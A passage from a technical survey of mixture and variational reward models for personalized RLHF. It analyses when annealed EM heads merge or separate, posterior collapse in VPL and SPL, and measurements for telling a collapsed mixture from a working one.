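Above a certain temperature, the heads merge. To find it, start two equally weighted heads at the pooled model and move them apart by $\pm\epsilon d$, as in the earlier second-order expansion. Under the tempered objective, annotator $i$'s gain becomes

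$$\tfrac12\epsilon^2\left(\frac{a_i^2}{T} - b_i\right), \qquad\text{so separation pays only if}\qquad T < T_c = \frac{\sum_i a_i^2}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

The temperature divides the benefit of separating and leaves the cost alone. Suppose each annotator has $m$ comparisons, the pooled model is calibrated, $d$ affects every comparison equally, and any two residuals of the same person have correlation $\rho$. The critical temperature is then

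$$T_c = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

This expression is called the design effect in survey statistics, where it is the factor by which correlated answers inflate a variance. With 20 comparisons and a correlation of 0.1, it is 2.9, so at $T = 10$ the heads would become duplicates no matter how different they were at first.

In the running example, two equally common types of annotator pick the first response with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The correlation is 0.36, and $T_c$ is 7.8 for 20 comparisons. $T_c$ drops to 4.2 if one type makes up only 10% of annotators. If the types are equally common but disagree on two of the 20 comparisons, $T_c$ is about 1.4, because only those two help to separate the types.

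$T_c$ is exactly 1 with one comparison per person or with comparison-level assignment. Any temperature above 1 then merges the heads. The likelihood is flat at $T = 1$, so annealing down to 1 does not separate them, and the mixture is left with duplicate heads.

A method for clustering graphs has the same kind of threshold. *Optimizing an Organized Modularity Measure for Topographic Graph Clustering* (2010) proves that uniform assignment in this method is stable above a temperature computed from the largest eigenvalues of two matrices. The paper uses that temperature to choose an annealing schedule, but notes that it is a very conservative estimate of where the clusters first separate.

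A developer with linear heads on frozen features could compute $T_c$ before training, since it is the largest ratio of $\sum_i a_i^2$ to $\sum_i b_i$ over all directions $d$. But chance inflates this ratio. If 1,000 annotators all have the same taste, a rough random-matrix estimate puts the largest ratio near 9 with 4,096 features and about 1.4 with 30. With 4,096 features, unregularized heads would begin to separate along accidental patterns at a temperature near 9, long before a real type with a $T_c$ of 2.9 could emerge, so slow cooling does not protect against memorization.

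### How fast to cool

Near the pooled model, each EM round multiplies the separation between the heads by $T_c/T$, where $T_c$ is the critical temperature. With $T_c = 2.9$, the factor is 0.29 at $T = 10$, 1.16 at $T = 2.5$ and 2.9 at $T = 1$. Cooling slowly through $T_c$ lets the strongest disagreement emerge first. If a second direction of disagreement has a critical temperature of 2.0, then at $T = 2.4$ separation along the strongest direction grows by a fifth each round while separation along the second shrinks. At $T = 1$ both grow, and the random start has more influence on which direction the heads separate along.

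A hot start can also greatly reduce the separation between components. *Tumor Radiogenomics with Bayesian Layered Variable Selection* (2021), which uses annealing in a Bayesian model of tumor data, starts $1/T$ at 0.01 and raises it by 10% per iteration until it reaches 1, which takes 49 iterations. If a reward mixture with $T_c = 2.9$ followed this schedule with complete M-steps, the separation would shrink by a factor of about $10^{27}$ overall. 32-bit numbers carry only about seven significant digits, so rounding would erase the difference between two weights of ordinary size long before the end. Even in exact arithmetic, EM would need another 58 rounds at $T = 1$ to restore the original separation.

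Starting at a temperature of 3.5 and cooling by 5% per round takes 26 rounds and multiplies the separation by about 58,000. It therefore makes sense to start only slightly above $T_c$. It also makes sense to add a little fresh noise to the heads during cooling, since exact copies otherwise stay identical at every temperature. Twenty-six rounds take little compute for linear heads, but the EM-DPO runs on Mistral 7B had only five rounds.

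Annealing conflicts with a warm start. Five complete rounds at $T = 10$ would shrink the differences created by a k-means initialization to 0.2% of their original size. This helps if k-means grouped people by topic, but it discards useful information if k-means found real types. Heads that start as slightly perturbed copies of a pooled model have less to gain from annealing, because they are already nearly identical, as a high temperature would make them.

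### Hard assignment and temperatures below 1

Hard assignment separates the heads even when everyone has the same preferences. In that case $T_c$ is 1, so separating the heads improves the objective at every temperature below 1.

Suppose every annotator chooses between the same two responses 20 times, each time by coin flip. Hard assignment without mixture weights can put annotators who picked the first response more than ten times under one head and the rest under the other, splitting ties evenly. The refitted heads give the first response probabilities of 0.59 and 0.41, and the next E-step returns the same groups. Soft EM at $T = 1$ has no such false optimum with unlimited annotators, because the pooled model already describes the population.

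If the E-step includes the mixture weights, a low temperature can bring back the absorbing head. When two heads are identical, each round raises the ratio of their weights to the power $1/T$. At $T = 0.5$, this squares the ratio, so a head that starts with 51% of the weight has 99% after seven rounds. At $T = 2$, the weights move toward equality, and at $T = 1$ they stay the same.

Briefly lowering the temperature below 1 can still speed up convergence. Naim and Gildea proposed this as "anti-annealing" in *Convergence of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures with Unbalanced Mixing Coefficients* (2012), because plain EM converges slowly when some components are much larger than others. *Fitting large mixture models using stochastic component selection* reports that an anti-annealing schedule led to better local optima on large Gaussian mixtures, both for ordinary EM and for two stochastic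 versions.

The choice between hard assignment and soft assignment at $T = 1$ matters mainly for annotators with short records. Suppose two equally common types of annotator pick the first response with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and each annotator answers ten times. Soft EM can recover those values, but hard EM settles near 0.65 and 0.35 because it assigns annotators to the wrong type when their records look more like that type's.

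No published study appears to have trained the same reward mixture with both hard and soft assignments. *MoPLEx* compared MaxMin-RLHF, which uses hard assignments, with EM-DPO, which uses soft ones, but both assigned rankings about as well as chance.

### Results on Gaussian mixtures

The clearest evidence for annealing comes from *Deterministic Approximate EM Algorithm* (Lartigue, Durrleman and Allassonnière, 2020), which proves that, under mild conditions, tempered EM keeps the usual convergence guarantee for any schedule that ends at $T = 1$. This does not rule out collapse, because the guarantee covers only convergence to a stationary point and a pooled solution is a stationary point.

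Their experiment used three equally common Gaussian clusters, two of them close together and the third far away. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 points for each of three distances between the neighboring clusters. One start placed all three centers near the mean of the data, with a tiny perturbation to make them distinct. The other start was deliberately misleading, with two centers in the isolated cluster and only one in a neighboring cluster. From there, plain EM can easily end in the kind of bad local maximum that Jin and colleagues constructed. The table gives the average relative error in the position of one of the neighboring clusters:

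| Neighboring clusters | Start | Plain EM | Tempered EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest apart | Near the mean | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Farthest apart | Misleading | 1.52 | 0.29 |
| Intermediate | Near the mean | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Intermediate | Misleading | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Closest | Near the mean | 1.56 | 0.31 |
| Closest | Misleading | 1.79 | 0.39 |

Tempering reduced the error by a factor of four to thirteen, and it often moved a center across the empty region, which plain EM rarely does. It did not always work. With the misleading start and the clusters farthest apart, the error had a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.64, which suggests that most runs succeeded and a minority failed badly.

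Lartigue and colleagues chose the schedules by grid search and needed different ones for the two starts, with initial settings of 5 and 100. Most runs used an oscillating temperature, which locks in the obvious assignments as it falls and lets the ambiguous ones change when it rises again. For the misleading start, an exponential decay worked as well. It fell from 100 to about 1.2 in four rounds, so it acted more like a reset of the assignments than slow cooling.

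Since Gaussian mixtures can reveal merged groups from single observations, these results are probably too optimistic for reward heads with few comparisons per person.

### Annealed neural heads

*Annealed Multiple Choice Learning* (Perera, Letzelter and colleagues, 2024) applies annealing to multiple choice learning, which normally trains only the best head on each example. The annealed version divides each example among the heads by a tempered softmax of the losses and lowers the temperature to 0, so training ends with hard assignment. The assignment doesn't use mixture weights.

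For squared error, they derive that all heads merge above a critical temperature of twice the largest variance of the targets given the input. If the targets have Gaussian noise of known size, this is a likelihood temperature of the total variance divided by the noise variance. The formula $1 + (m-1)\rho$ is the same kind of ratio for an annotator's summed residuals. In their synthetic runs, the loss fell until the heads reached the conditional mean, stayed flat until the temperature fell below the threshold, and then fell again as the heads split into groups and subgroups. A developer who stops training when the validation loss levels off could therefore end up with duplicate heads.

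With five heads, annealing reduced the best head's error on seven of ten standard regression datasets and increased it on the other three. Those three datasets were small, with 506 to 1,599 examples, and several differences were within one standard deviation. The temperature fell a hundredfold every 90 epochs of a 1,000-epoch run, so assignment was effectively hard for most of training.

Perera and colleagues measured collapse more directly in a speech-separation test, where the network had to recover two speakers' voices from a mixed recording. With hard assignment, some seeds collapsed, and quality over three seeds averaged 16.30 decibels with a standard deviation of 0.59. With annealing, the average was 16.85 with a standard deviation of 0.13. With three speakers, the methods scored about the same, at 10.06 and 10.00. The researchers list the annealing schedule as a limitation because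 it is hard to tune, depends on the optimizer and learning rate, and may lengthen training.

They also tested an older remedy that gives every losing head a small fixed share of each example. Because that share never shrinks, it keeps pulling the heads toward the average. In the 0.8 and 0.2 example, a 10% share for the losing head would leave the two heads at 0.74 and 0.26. On the largest regression dataset, this method had roughly twice the error of annealing (9.09 against 4.46).

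*COMPOTE* (Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2026) used the annealed loss to recommend products, with heads that output probabilities and train on log-loss, as reward heads do. On three datasets of Amazon reviews, heads that always received equal shares of every example ended with a cosine similarity of 1.00 between their outputs, as did heads chosen by a learned router. Annealed heads ended between 0.58 and 0.64 and ranked products better.

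The first of these controls confirms that permanently uniform assignment produces duplicates. Neither control used hard assignment from the beginning, so the comparison doesn't show whether annealing works better than letting the heads compete without it.

The annealed heads also won almost equal shares of the test examples, 32.0% to 34.4% each with three heads. Castres Saint Martin and colleagues prove that the hard log-loss favors equal shares, because it falls by the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal. Adding $\log w_k$ to each head's score would cancel that advantage exactly. A reward mixture annealed to temperature 0 without these weights could have a similar bias toward equal groups, though clearly separated types would counteract it.

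Hard assignment has also been used with language models. Letzelter describes a method that gives each training text to whichever of several low-rank adapters assigns it the highest probability, with an option to relax this rule. A text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small differences between adapters add up across tokens, as they do across an annotator's choices. A useful temperature would therefore have to increase with the length of the text.

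### Gumbel-Softmax sampling

Gumbel-Softmax sampling replaces the computed responsibilities with random ones. It adds independent noise $g_k$ from a Gumbel distribution to each head's log-score and applies a softmax with temperature $\tau$:

$$z_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log w_kp_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big((\log w_lp_l + g_l)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that head $k$ gives to the observed choice. With this noise, head $k$ has the largest noisy score with probability exactly equal to its ordinary responsibility. As $\tau$ approaches 0, each sample becomes a hard assignment, but the average over samples is the ordinary soft responsibility, so cooling $\tau$ to 0 corresponds to cooling $T$ to 1. A high $\tau$ makes the shares nearly equal and merges the heads much as a high $T$ does.

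In practice $\tau$ can't go all the way to 0. *A learning framework for winner-take-all networks with stochastic synapses* (2017) keeps it well above 0 because the gradients through the samples diverge as it approaches 0, and Bohne and colleagues recommend values above 0.5 to limit gradient variance.

Bohne and colleagues propose this sampling as an alternative to the E-step in Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO. They define the scores as above, but their printed sampling formula leaves out $p_k$ and uses only the mixture weights. Samples drawn with that formula would not depend on the annotator's choice. Each head in Mix-DPO would then train on a random share of the same comparisons, and on average every head would move toward the pooled model.

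*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Gumbel-Softmax weights in a preference model for data that stay on users' devices. The weights determine how much the estimate of each user's taste draws on information from other devices. They don't assign annotators to reward heads, so the method doesn't test annealed assignment.

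### The schedule proposed for Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO

The most explicit annealing plan for preference mixtures is also in the appendix by Bohne and colleagues. It switches their regularizers on and off in three phases. The last column gives the temperature that each phase implies, using the corrected signs from the discussion of regularizers:

| Phase | Purpose | Terms that affect the responsibilities | Implied $T$ |
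|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Keep all heads in use | $\lambda_{\text{ent}}$, $\lambda_{\text{unif}}$ | $\lambda_{\text{ent}} + \lambda_{\text{unif}}$ |
| Middle | Specialize | $\lambda_{\text{conf}}$ | Negative, so assignment is hard |
| Late | Stabilize | $\lambda_{\text{conf}}$, $\lambda_w$ | $\lambda_w - \lambda_{\text{conf}}$ |

The early phase also pulls the mixture weights toward equal shares. When both early coefficients are 1, the temperature is 2. These methods assign each comparison separately, so the critical temperature is 1 and each complete round would halve the separation between the heads. The early phase would therefore keep all heads in use but make their rewards more similar.

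The middle phase then separates them whether or not types exist. In the late phase, $\lambda_w = 1$ and $\lambda_{\text{conf}} = 0.5$ give a temperature of 0.5. At that temperature, a small lead in weight grows because the ratio between the weights is squared every round. The formula as printed would instead divide by zero with equal early coefficients, and in the middle phase a larger $\lambda_{\text{conf}}$ would flatten the assignments it is meant to sharpen.

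The reported Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO experiments use neither the schedule nor the sampling. *PrefMoE*'s stated objective has a balance penalty but no annealing, and no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have annealed the responsibilities of a mixture reward model. Annotator-level assignment would test annealing more fairly. With 20 linked comparisons per person, the critical temperature can be well above 1, so the heads can separate before the schedule ends.

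## Does a continuous user variable avoid the problem?

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan et al., 2024) presents variational preference learning (VPL), which describes each user by a vector $z$ instead of a type and has no heads. An encoder network takes a few of the user's past comparisons and outputs a normal distribution over $z$. A single reward model takes a sample of $z$ along with the prompt and response, so the same response can get different rewards for different users. A new user only has to supply a few comparisons, because the encoder needs no retraining.

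For user $i$, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_i}\Big[\sum_j \log \sigma\big(r(x_j,y_j^+,z)-r(x_j,y_j^-,z)\big)\Big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i\,\|\,p),$$

where $q_i$ is the encoder's distribution for that user and $p$ is a standard normal distribution, called the prior. The first term measures how well the model predicts the user's choices. The second penalizes the encoder for moving away from the prior, with strength $\beta$.

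### Posterior collapse and duplicate heads

If $z$ could take only K values, with prior probabilities $w_k$, and $\beta$ were 1, this objective would be the lower bound that EM maximizes. The encoder's distribution would correspond to the responsibilities, which EM computes exactly with Bayes' rule and VPL approximates with a trained network.

In posterior collapse, the reward model does not use $z$ and behaves as a pooled model. Distinguishing users then does not improve the fit, so the encoder's output drifts toward the prior. The equivalent in a mixture is duplicate heads, which make the E-step return the mixture weights for every annotator.

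Collapse can be harder to escape in VPL than in a mixture model. In a mixture, once two heads differ slightly, Bayes' rule immediately gives annotators different responsibilities. In VPL, the encoder and the reward model have to learn together. The encoder gets no signal about which comparisons matter while the reward model's output does not depend on $z$. But $z$ is only noise until the encoder becomes informative, so training pushes the reward model to disregard it.

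The penalty weight $\beta$ acts as a temperature. For a fixed reward model, the best $q_i$ is proportional to $p(z)L_i(z)^{1/\beta}$, where $L_i(z)$ is the likelihood of the user's choices. Using the vector improves the objective only if $\beta$ is below $1+(m-1)\rho$, which is also the critical temperature for two heads. A continuous variable therefore needs several linked comparisons per person, just as a mixture does.

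### Where VPL collapsed

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users. In their Pets dataset, two types of user agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about cats and dogs. Their UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 datasets use UltraFeedback and have two and four types of user, each judging responses by a different criterion. With GPT-2, VPL predicted 75% of choices on UF-P-2 and 61% on UF-P-4, compared with 50% and 53% for a pooled model. Poddar and colleagues had removed the comparisons on which all types agreed, which makes knowing the user more valuable.

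In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found much less benefit with Llama models and up to eight comparisons per user. In plots of the user vectors, the two types in Pets formed separate clusters, but the types in each UF-P dataset merged into one cluster.

Kim and Kim also counted active units, the coordinates of the vector whose mean varies noticeably between users. The table gives accuracy at $\beta = 3\times10^{-6}$ and the share of the 1,024 coordinates that were active. SPL is their method, described below.

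| Dataset and model | Pooled | VPL | SPL | VPL active units | SPL active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, 3B | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Pets, 8B | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |
| UF-P-2, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 88% | 93% |
| UF-P-2, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% | 91% | 97% |
| UF-P-4, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 0% | 82% |
| UF-P-4, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 0% | 96% |

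On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units at any of the three penalty weights tested. On UF-P-2, it had none at the smallest weight, $3\times10^{-7}$, but had some at the two larger ones. If the penalty were causing the collapse, the smallest weight should have been the least likely to produce it.

The weights are also far below the threshold. Kim and Kim's objective averages over a user's comparisons instead of summing them, so with eight comparisons a weight of $3\times10^{-6}$ corresponds to a temperature of about 0.00002. At that temperature the objective strongly favors using the vector, so the collapse on UF-P-4 looks like an optimization failure. SPL's success on the same data supports this. Once the reward model ignores $z$, even a tiny penalty can complete the collapse, because AdamW rescales small gradients.

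On UF-P-2, the encoder distinguished users, with about 90% of the coordinates active at the middle weight, but VPL was no more accurate than the pooled model.

A common defense against collapse is to start the penalty at zero and raise it gradually. Kim and Kim used a version of this that repeats every 10,000 steps, but at their stated batch size, two epochs of UF-P-4 take only about 3,500 steps, so training would end before the first cycle finished.

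### Two proposed causes and a test with inverted choices

Kim and Kim suggest two causes. The first is that people's choices are noisy and long texts are hard to compress into a vector, so the encoder learns unstable vectors and the reward model stops relying on them. The second is that the reward model already receives the whole prompt and response, which is enough to predict most choices without $z$.

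The second cause applies only partly to preferences. It comes from text generation, where a strong decoder can often predict the next word without a latent variable. But when two users disagree about the same pair of responses, the responses themselves don't reveal which user is choosing. The reward model can predict choices without $z$ only when users agree, the prompt reveals the user's type, or the model has memorized the training labels. The first cause therefore seems more important, but Kim and Kim don't vary the strength of the encoder and the reward model separately.

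One experiment tested whether the encoder responds to a user's choices. For each user in Pets, it swapped the chosen and rejected responses in every comparison, which created a fictitious user with the opposite preferences. With Llama 3.2 3B, the swap reversed the sign of the user vector's mean and left its variance unchanged. With Llama 3.1 8B, the swap changed neither, so the encoder was not using the choices.

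The 8B result doesn't fit the accuracy table perfectly. A collapsed VPL should do no better than a well-trained pooled model, but VPL scored 75% on Pets with the 8B model, compared with 61% for the pooled model. The run in the swap test may have used different settings, or the pooled model may have been poorly trained.

### How swap-guided preference learning works

Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) turns the pattern from the successful run into a training rule. It has three parts.

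The first is an extra loss on the encoder. Let $\mu$ and $\ell$ be the mean and log-variance for a user, and $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ those for the fictitious opposite. The loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big)+\eta\,\tfrac12\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big).$$

The first term is 0 if the mean reverses when the choices do, and 1 if the encoder returns the same nonzero mean for the original and reversed choices. The loss therefore penalizes an encoder that ignores the choices, but it doesn't require the reward model to use the encoder's output. The fictitious user also reverses preferences that everyone shares, such as a preference for coherent answers, so part of what the encoder learns may not distinguish real users.

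The second part bends the normal distribution into a more flexible shape, which can have several peaks. The encoder outputs an additional vector, $c$ for the user and $c'$ for the opposite. SPL splits it into $c_d = (c-c')/2$, which changes sign when the choices are inverted, and $c_s = (c+c')/2$, which doesn't. It then transforms the sampled vector twice:

$$z_k = \mu_k(z_{k-1}, c_d) + \sigma_k(z_{k-1}, c_s)\odot z_{k-1}.$$

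Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are small networks and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The part that depends on the user's preferences shifts the vector, and the rest only rescales it.

The third part changes how the reward model uses $z$. VPL appends $z$ to the representation of the response, while SPL uses it to scale and shift every coordinate of that representation.

SPL was about five points more accurate than VPL on UF-P-4 but only about one point more accurate on UF-P-2. It had active units at every penalty weight tested. When Kim and Kim flipped 25% of the UF-P-4 labels, SPL on the 3B model still scored 61.4%, while VPL scored 57.0%.

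They also trained versions with some parts removed. These are the results for the 8B model on UF-P-4:

| Parts included | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss only | 57.2% | 0% |
| Scaling and shifting only | 57.0% | 0% |
| Extra loss, scaling and shifting | 56.9% | 0% |
| Transformation only | 59.1% | 11% |
| Transformation and extra loss | 62.1% | 94% |
| Transformation, scaling and shifting | 62.1% | 93% |
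| All three | 62.2% | 96% |

Every version without the transformation collapsed. With the transformation, adding either of the other two parts achieved nearly the full gain. The extra loss mattered more on the 3B model, where removing it lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%.

Kim and Kim attribute the transformation's effect to its ability to represent several peaks. But each simulated user has only one type, and a plain normal distribution can already place different users in different locations. The transformation also gives the user's choices a second route into $z$, through $c_d$, which might explain the gain equally well. Feeding $c_d$ into a plain normal distribution would help separate the two explanations.

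### How VPL compares with pooled models elsewhere

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) trained VPL and a pooled model on the same 0.6-billion-parameter language model. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) tested VPL on simulated driving and robotics tasks and report that it collapsed on long tasks with many possible states. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports more favorable results for VPL, using fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models in three domains.

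| Source | Test | Pooled | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| Lee and colleagues | Reddit TL;DR, 100 comparisons per user | 59.5% | 58.1% |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM dataset | 60.1% | 59.2% |
| Kalra and colleagues | Robot arm, four goals | 54.7% | 52.0% |
| Kalra and colleagues | Kitchen robot, two tasks | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | First domain | 59.3% | 58.3% |
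| *Personalized RewardBench* | Second domain | 57.5% | 67.3% |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Third domain | 60.9% | 67.0% |

Collapse alone would make VPL about as accurate as a pooled model, so its deficit of almost four points on PersonalLLM needs another explanation, such as overfitting or noise that the vector adds to the rewards. *Using Context Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on personalized reward models, reports that VPL scored 50.0% on PersonalLLM and 50.2% on UF-P-2, no better than chance.

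*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger deficit on Chatbot Arena conversations, where VPL scored 65% and a pooled model scored 80%. But VPL used GPT-2 and the pooled model used features from a stronger model, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the user vector.

The robotics tests give the clearest evidence that VPL can miss information in the data. Kalra and colleagues trained their own method with the same information about who made each choice. The method learns similar representations for trajectories chosen by the same person, then extracts the main directions of preference. It scored 93% on the robot arm and 100% on the two-task kitchen, where VPL was near 50%.

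### Bringing groups back through the prior

Koo and colleagues built their federated method, which leaves data on users' devices (clients), on VPL. They attribute collapse to clients that have few comparisons, all reflecting one kind of preference. With so little evidence, the penalty outweighs the gain from predicting choices and pulls every client toward the same prior.

One method replaces the standard normal prior with a weighted mixture of other clients' distributions. Each client learns its own Gumbel-Softmax weights, and the user vector stays continuous.

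The mixture prior lowers the KL penalty for representing distinct preferences. A distribution with unit variance and a mean at distance 3 from the origin has a KL divergence of $3^2/2 = 4.5$ nats from the standard normal prior. If half the mixture prior is that same distribution, the divergence is at most $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats. But if every client's distribution has already collapsed, the mixture has too, so something else has to separate the clients.

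A second loss does this by having the server divide the clients into two groups of equal size and pull each group's vectors toward a different prototype. The method therefore again fixes the number of groups in advance and makes the equal-size assumption that distorts mixtures with small minorities.

In the experiments, half the clients had comparisons about helpfulness and half had comparisons about harmlessness. A GPT-4-class model judged the trained policy's responses against those of the original model. The table compares the full method with federated VPL, which uses a standard prior and no second loss:

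| Model and clients | VPL, helpful | Full method, helpful | VPL, harmless | Full method, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B, 10 clients | 62.2% | 66.5% | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B, 100 clients | 53.1% | 55.2% | 77.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemma-2B, 10 clients | 66.8% | 73.2% | 89.2% | 96.3% |
| Gemma-2B, 100 clients | 53.3% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 92.5% |

The full method also did better than VPL on clients it had not trained on, with win rates of 63% versus 49% for helpfulness and 91% versus 75% for harmlessness. Each evaluation used at most 30 samples, so a single win rate can have a standard error of about nine points, but the full method beat VPL in all 12 main comparisons.

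The evidence for collapse itself is weaker, because Koo and colleagues show it only in plots of the vectors and don't count active units. Federated VPL, which they describe as collapsed, beat a single shared DPO policy by 14 points on helpfulness with Qwen and ten clients, so it can't have been equivalent to that policy.

Their printed reward formula adds a function of $z$ to the scores for "A" and "B" without using the content of the two responses. The vector can therefore make a client favor whichever response comes first, but it can't represent a preference for harmless answers. Either the implementation differs from the formula or the gains come from another part of the system.

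Lee and colleagues also reintroduce groups, in the form of K shared reward functions. Each function has its own region in the space of user vectors, and the model uses these regions as a mixture prior. Replacing this prior with a standard normal lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 91.7% on PersonalLLM, from 62.9% to 61.1% on Reddit TL;DR with 150 comparisons per user, and from 61.8% to 60.2% on PRISM. The pooled model scored 90.4%, 60.9% and 60.1%, so the replacement removed most of the gain from personalization. Removing a penalty that keeps the regions apart lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

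### What a continuous variable changes

Plain VPL has no K to choose and no heads to renumber. It also can't produce an absorbing head, because a single reward model trains on every user's data, so no component can lose its share. Users can differ by degree, which suits a population without distinct types.

The coordinates of the user vector are still arbitrary. A standard normal prior is unchanged by rotation, so two training runs can represent the same users with rotated vectors. Comparing individual coordinates across runs is therefore as misleading as comparing heads by number. A developer who needs a few policies to validate must also cluster the vectors, which still requires choosing K.

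Learning from only a few comparisons per user also remains difficult. With two to four comparisons per user on UF-P-4, SPL's lead over the pooled model shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2. In VPL, 31% of units were active, compared with none at the usual number of comparisons, but it was still no more accurate than the pooled model. Extra labels do not always help either. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), responses chosen with VPL beat the original model's 80% of the time whether users had answered 10 questions or 20.

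## How can one tell a collapsed mixture from a working one?

Training loss does not reliably show whether a mixture has collapsed. Heads that memorize can lower it further than heads that capture real types, and an absorbing head can have the same loss as a good pooled model. A developer has to measure how the heads divide the annotators and test whether that division helps predict new choices.

### Three measurements

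Let $\bar\gamma_k$ be head $k$'s average responsibility over $n$ annotators, and let $H$ be the entropy of a set of shares. Two numbers describe the division:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = e^{H(\bar\gamma)}, \qquad I = H(\bar\gamma) - \frac1n\sum_i H(\gamma_i).$$

$K_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of heads. It equals $K$ when all heads have the same average responsibility and 1 when one head has all the responsibility. $I$ is the mutual information between annotator and head, which some regularizers reward. It is zero when every annotator has the same responsibilities.

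The third number is the held-out gain over a pooled model. For each annotator, compute the responsibilities from some comparisons and use them to predict a withheld set $T_i$:

$$G = \frac{1}{\sum_i |T_i|}\sum_i\Big[\log\sum_k \gamma_{ik}\prod_{j\in T_i}p_{ijk} - \sum_{j\in T_i}\log p^{\text{pool}}_{ij}\Big].$$

The table gives the three numbers for two heads. In the rows with real types, the two types pick the first response with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and each annotator has 20 comparisons for computing responsibilities.

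| Outcome | Effective heads | Information (nats) | Held-out gain (nats per comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing head with 99% of the weight | 1.06 | 0 | About 0 |
| Duplicate heads with equal weights | 2 | 0 | About 0 |
| Memorizing heads, random halves | 2 | 0.69 | 0 or below |
| Working mixture, types 50% and 50% | 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Working mixture, types 90% and 10% | 1.38 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

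A low effective number doesn't prove collapse, as the last row shows. The small average gain in that row also obscures a large gain for the minority. Because the pooled model gives the first response a probability of 0.74, the mixture gains only 0.01 nats per comparison for the majority but 0.64 for the minority. The gain is therefore worth reporting separately for the annotators assigned to each head.

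With more heads, $e^I$ gives a rough count of the distinct patterns among them. Suppose five equally weighted heads consist of three copies of one reward function and two of another, and the annotators' choices clearly favor one function or the other. The effective number of heads is 5, but the information $I$ is 0.67 nats, so $e^I$ is about 2.

Hard assignment makes the information meaningless, because each annotator's entropy is zero even if the heads are duplicates. Computing soft responsibilities from the trained heads avoids this problem. PREC already does this in its E-step. Kim and colleagues calculate $\gamma_{ik}$, assign each user to the most likely head, and train every other head on that user with a small "leak" weight. The measurements should use $\gamma_{ik}$, not these training weights.

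Overconfident heads can also produce high information on held-out comparisons. One can check for this by splitting each annotator's held-out comparisons in half and computing the responsibilities separately for each half. If the heads represent stable tastes, the same head should usually have the highest responsibility in both halves.

### Shuffled annotators, repeated runs and planted types

Some information and even some gain can appear by chance or because a mixture has more parameters than a pooled model. To find out how much, a developer can randomly reassign each prompt's answers among the people who judged it, then repeat the entire training procedure. The pooled data don't change, but the answers listed under one annotator no longer all come from the same person.

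In the example with equal types, shuffling makes every annotator's choices look like coin flips. Hard assignment can still produce the false heads described earlier, at 0.59 and 0.41. Soft responsibilities from those heads contain about 0.18 nats of information, even though the held-out gain is slightly negative. Finding 0.18 nats in the original data would therefore not be evidence of types.

If only one person judged each prompt, the developer cannot exchange answers between people. The developer can instead keep each person's prompts and simulate the choices from the pooled model, provided that model is well calibrated. Both controls remove every persistent difference between people, including uninteresting ones such as a preference for long answers, so a mixture that passes them may not have found types anyone cares about.

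The types should also agree across random seeds and starting points, as measured by the adjusted Rand index. The index computed on shuffled data is a good baseline too, because repeated runs can agree on an artifact of the initialization.

To test the procedure, a developer can keep the real prompts and responses, simulate annotators with known reward functions, and check whether the heads recover those functions. Kim and colleagues ran this kind of test with simulated users in four locomotion environments. The users labeled different sets of trajectories, so the method could not group them by comparing their answers to the same questions.

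Planted types with opposite tastes and equal shares are easy to recover from long records. A more informative test finds the detection limit by gradually weakening the planted preference, for example from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, and shrinking one type from half the annotators to 5%. If the procedure reliably recovers a planted type with 10% of the annotators but finds nothing in the real data, a real type of that size and strength is unlikely. Without the planted test, the same null result could mean that training collapsed.

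### What do Mix-DPO's responsibilities show?

Bohne and colleagues interpret the average responsibilities of their three film-review heads, which moved from one third to about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, as specialization. These averages give an effective number of 2.996 heads out of 3, which rules out an absorbing head. But averages over the whole dataset can't show whether the heads specialized. Three identical heads with equal weights would give almost the same result, and so would three perfectly specialized heads if each kind of preference supplied a third of the data.

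Bohne and colleagues say each head's average is taken over data from the annotation style that corresponds to that head. If so, specialization should raise all three averages above one third. But their mean is exactly one third, and the first head's average fell. If each style had these three values in a different order across the heads, the mutual information between style and head would be only 0.0013 nats, out of a possible 1.10.

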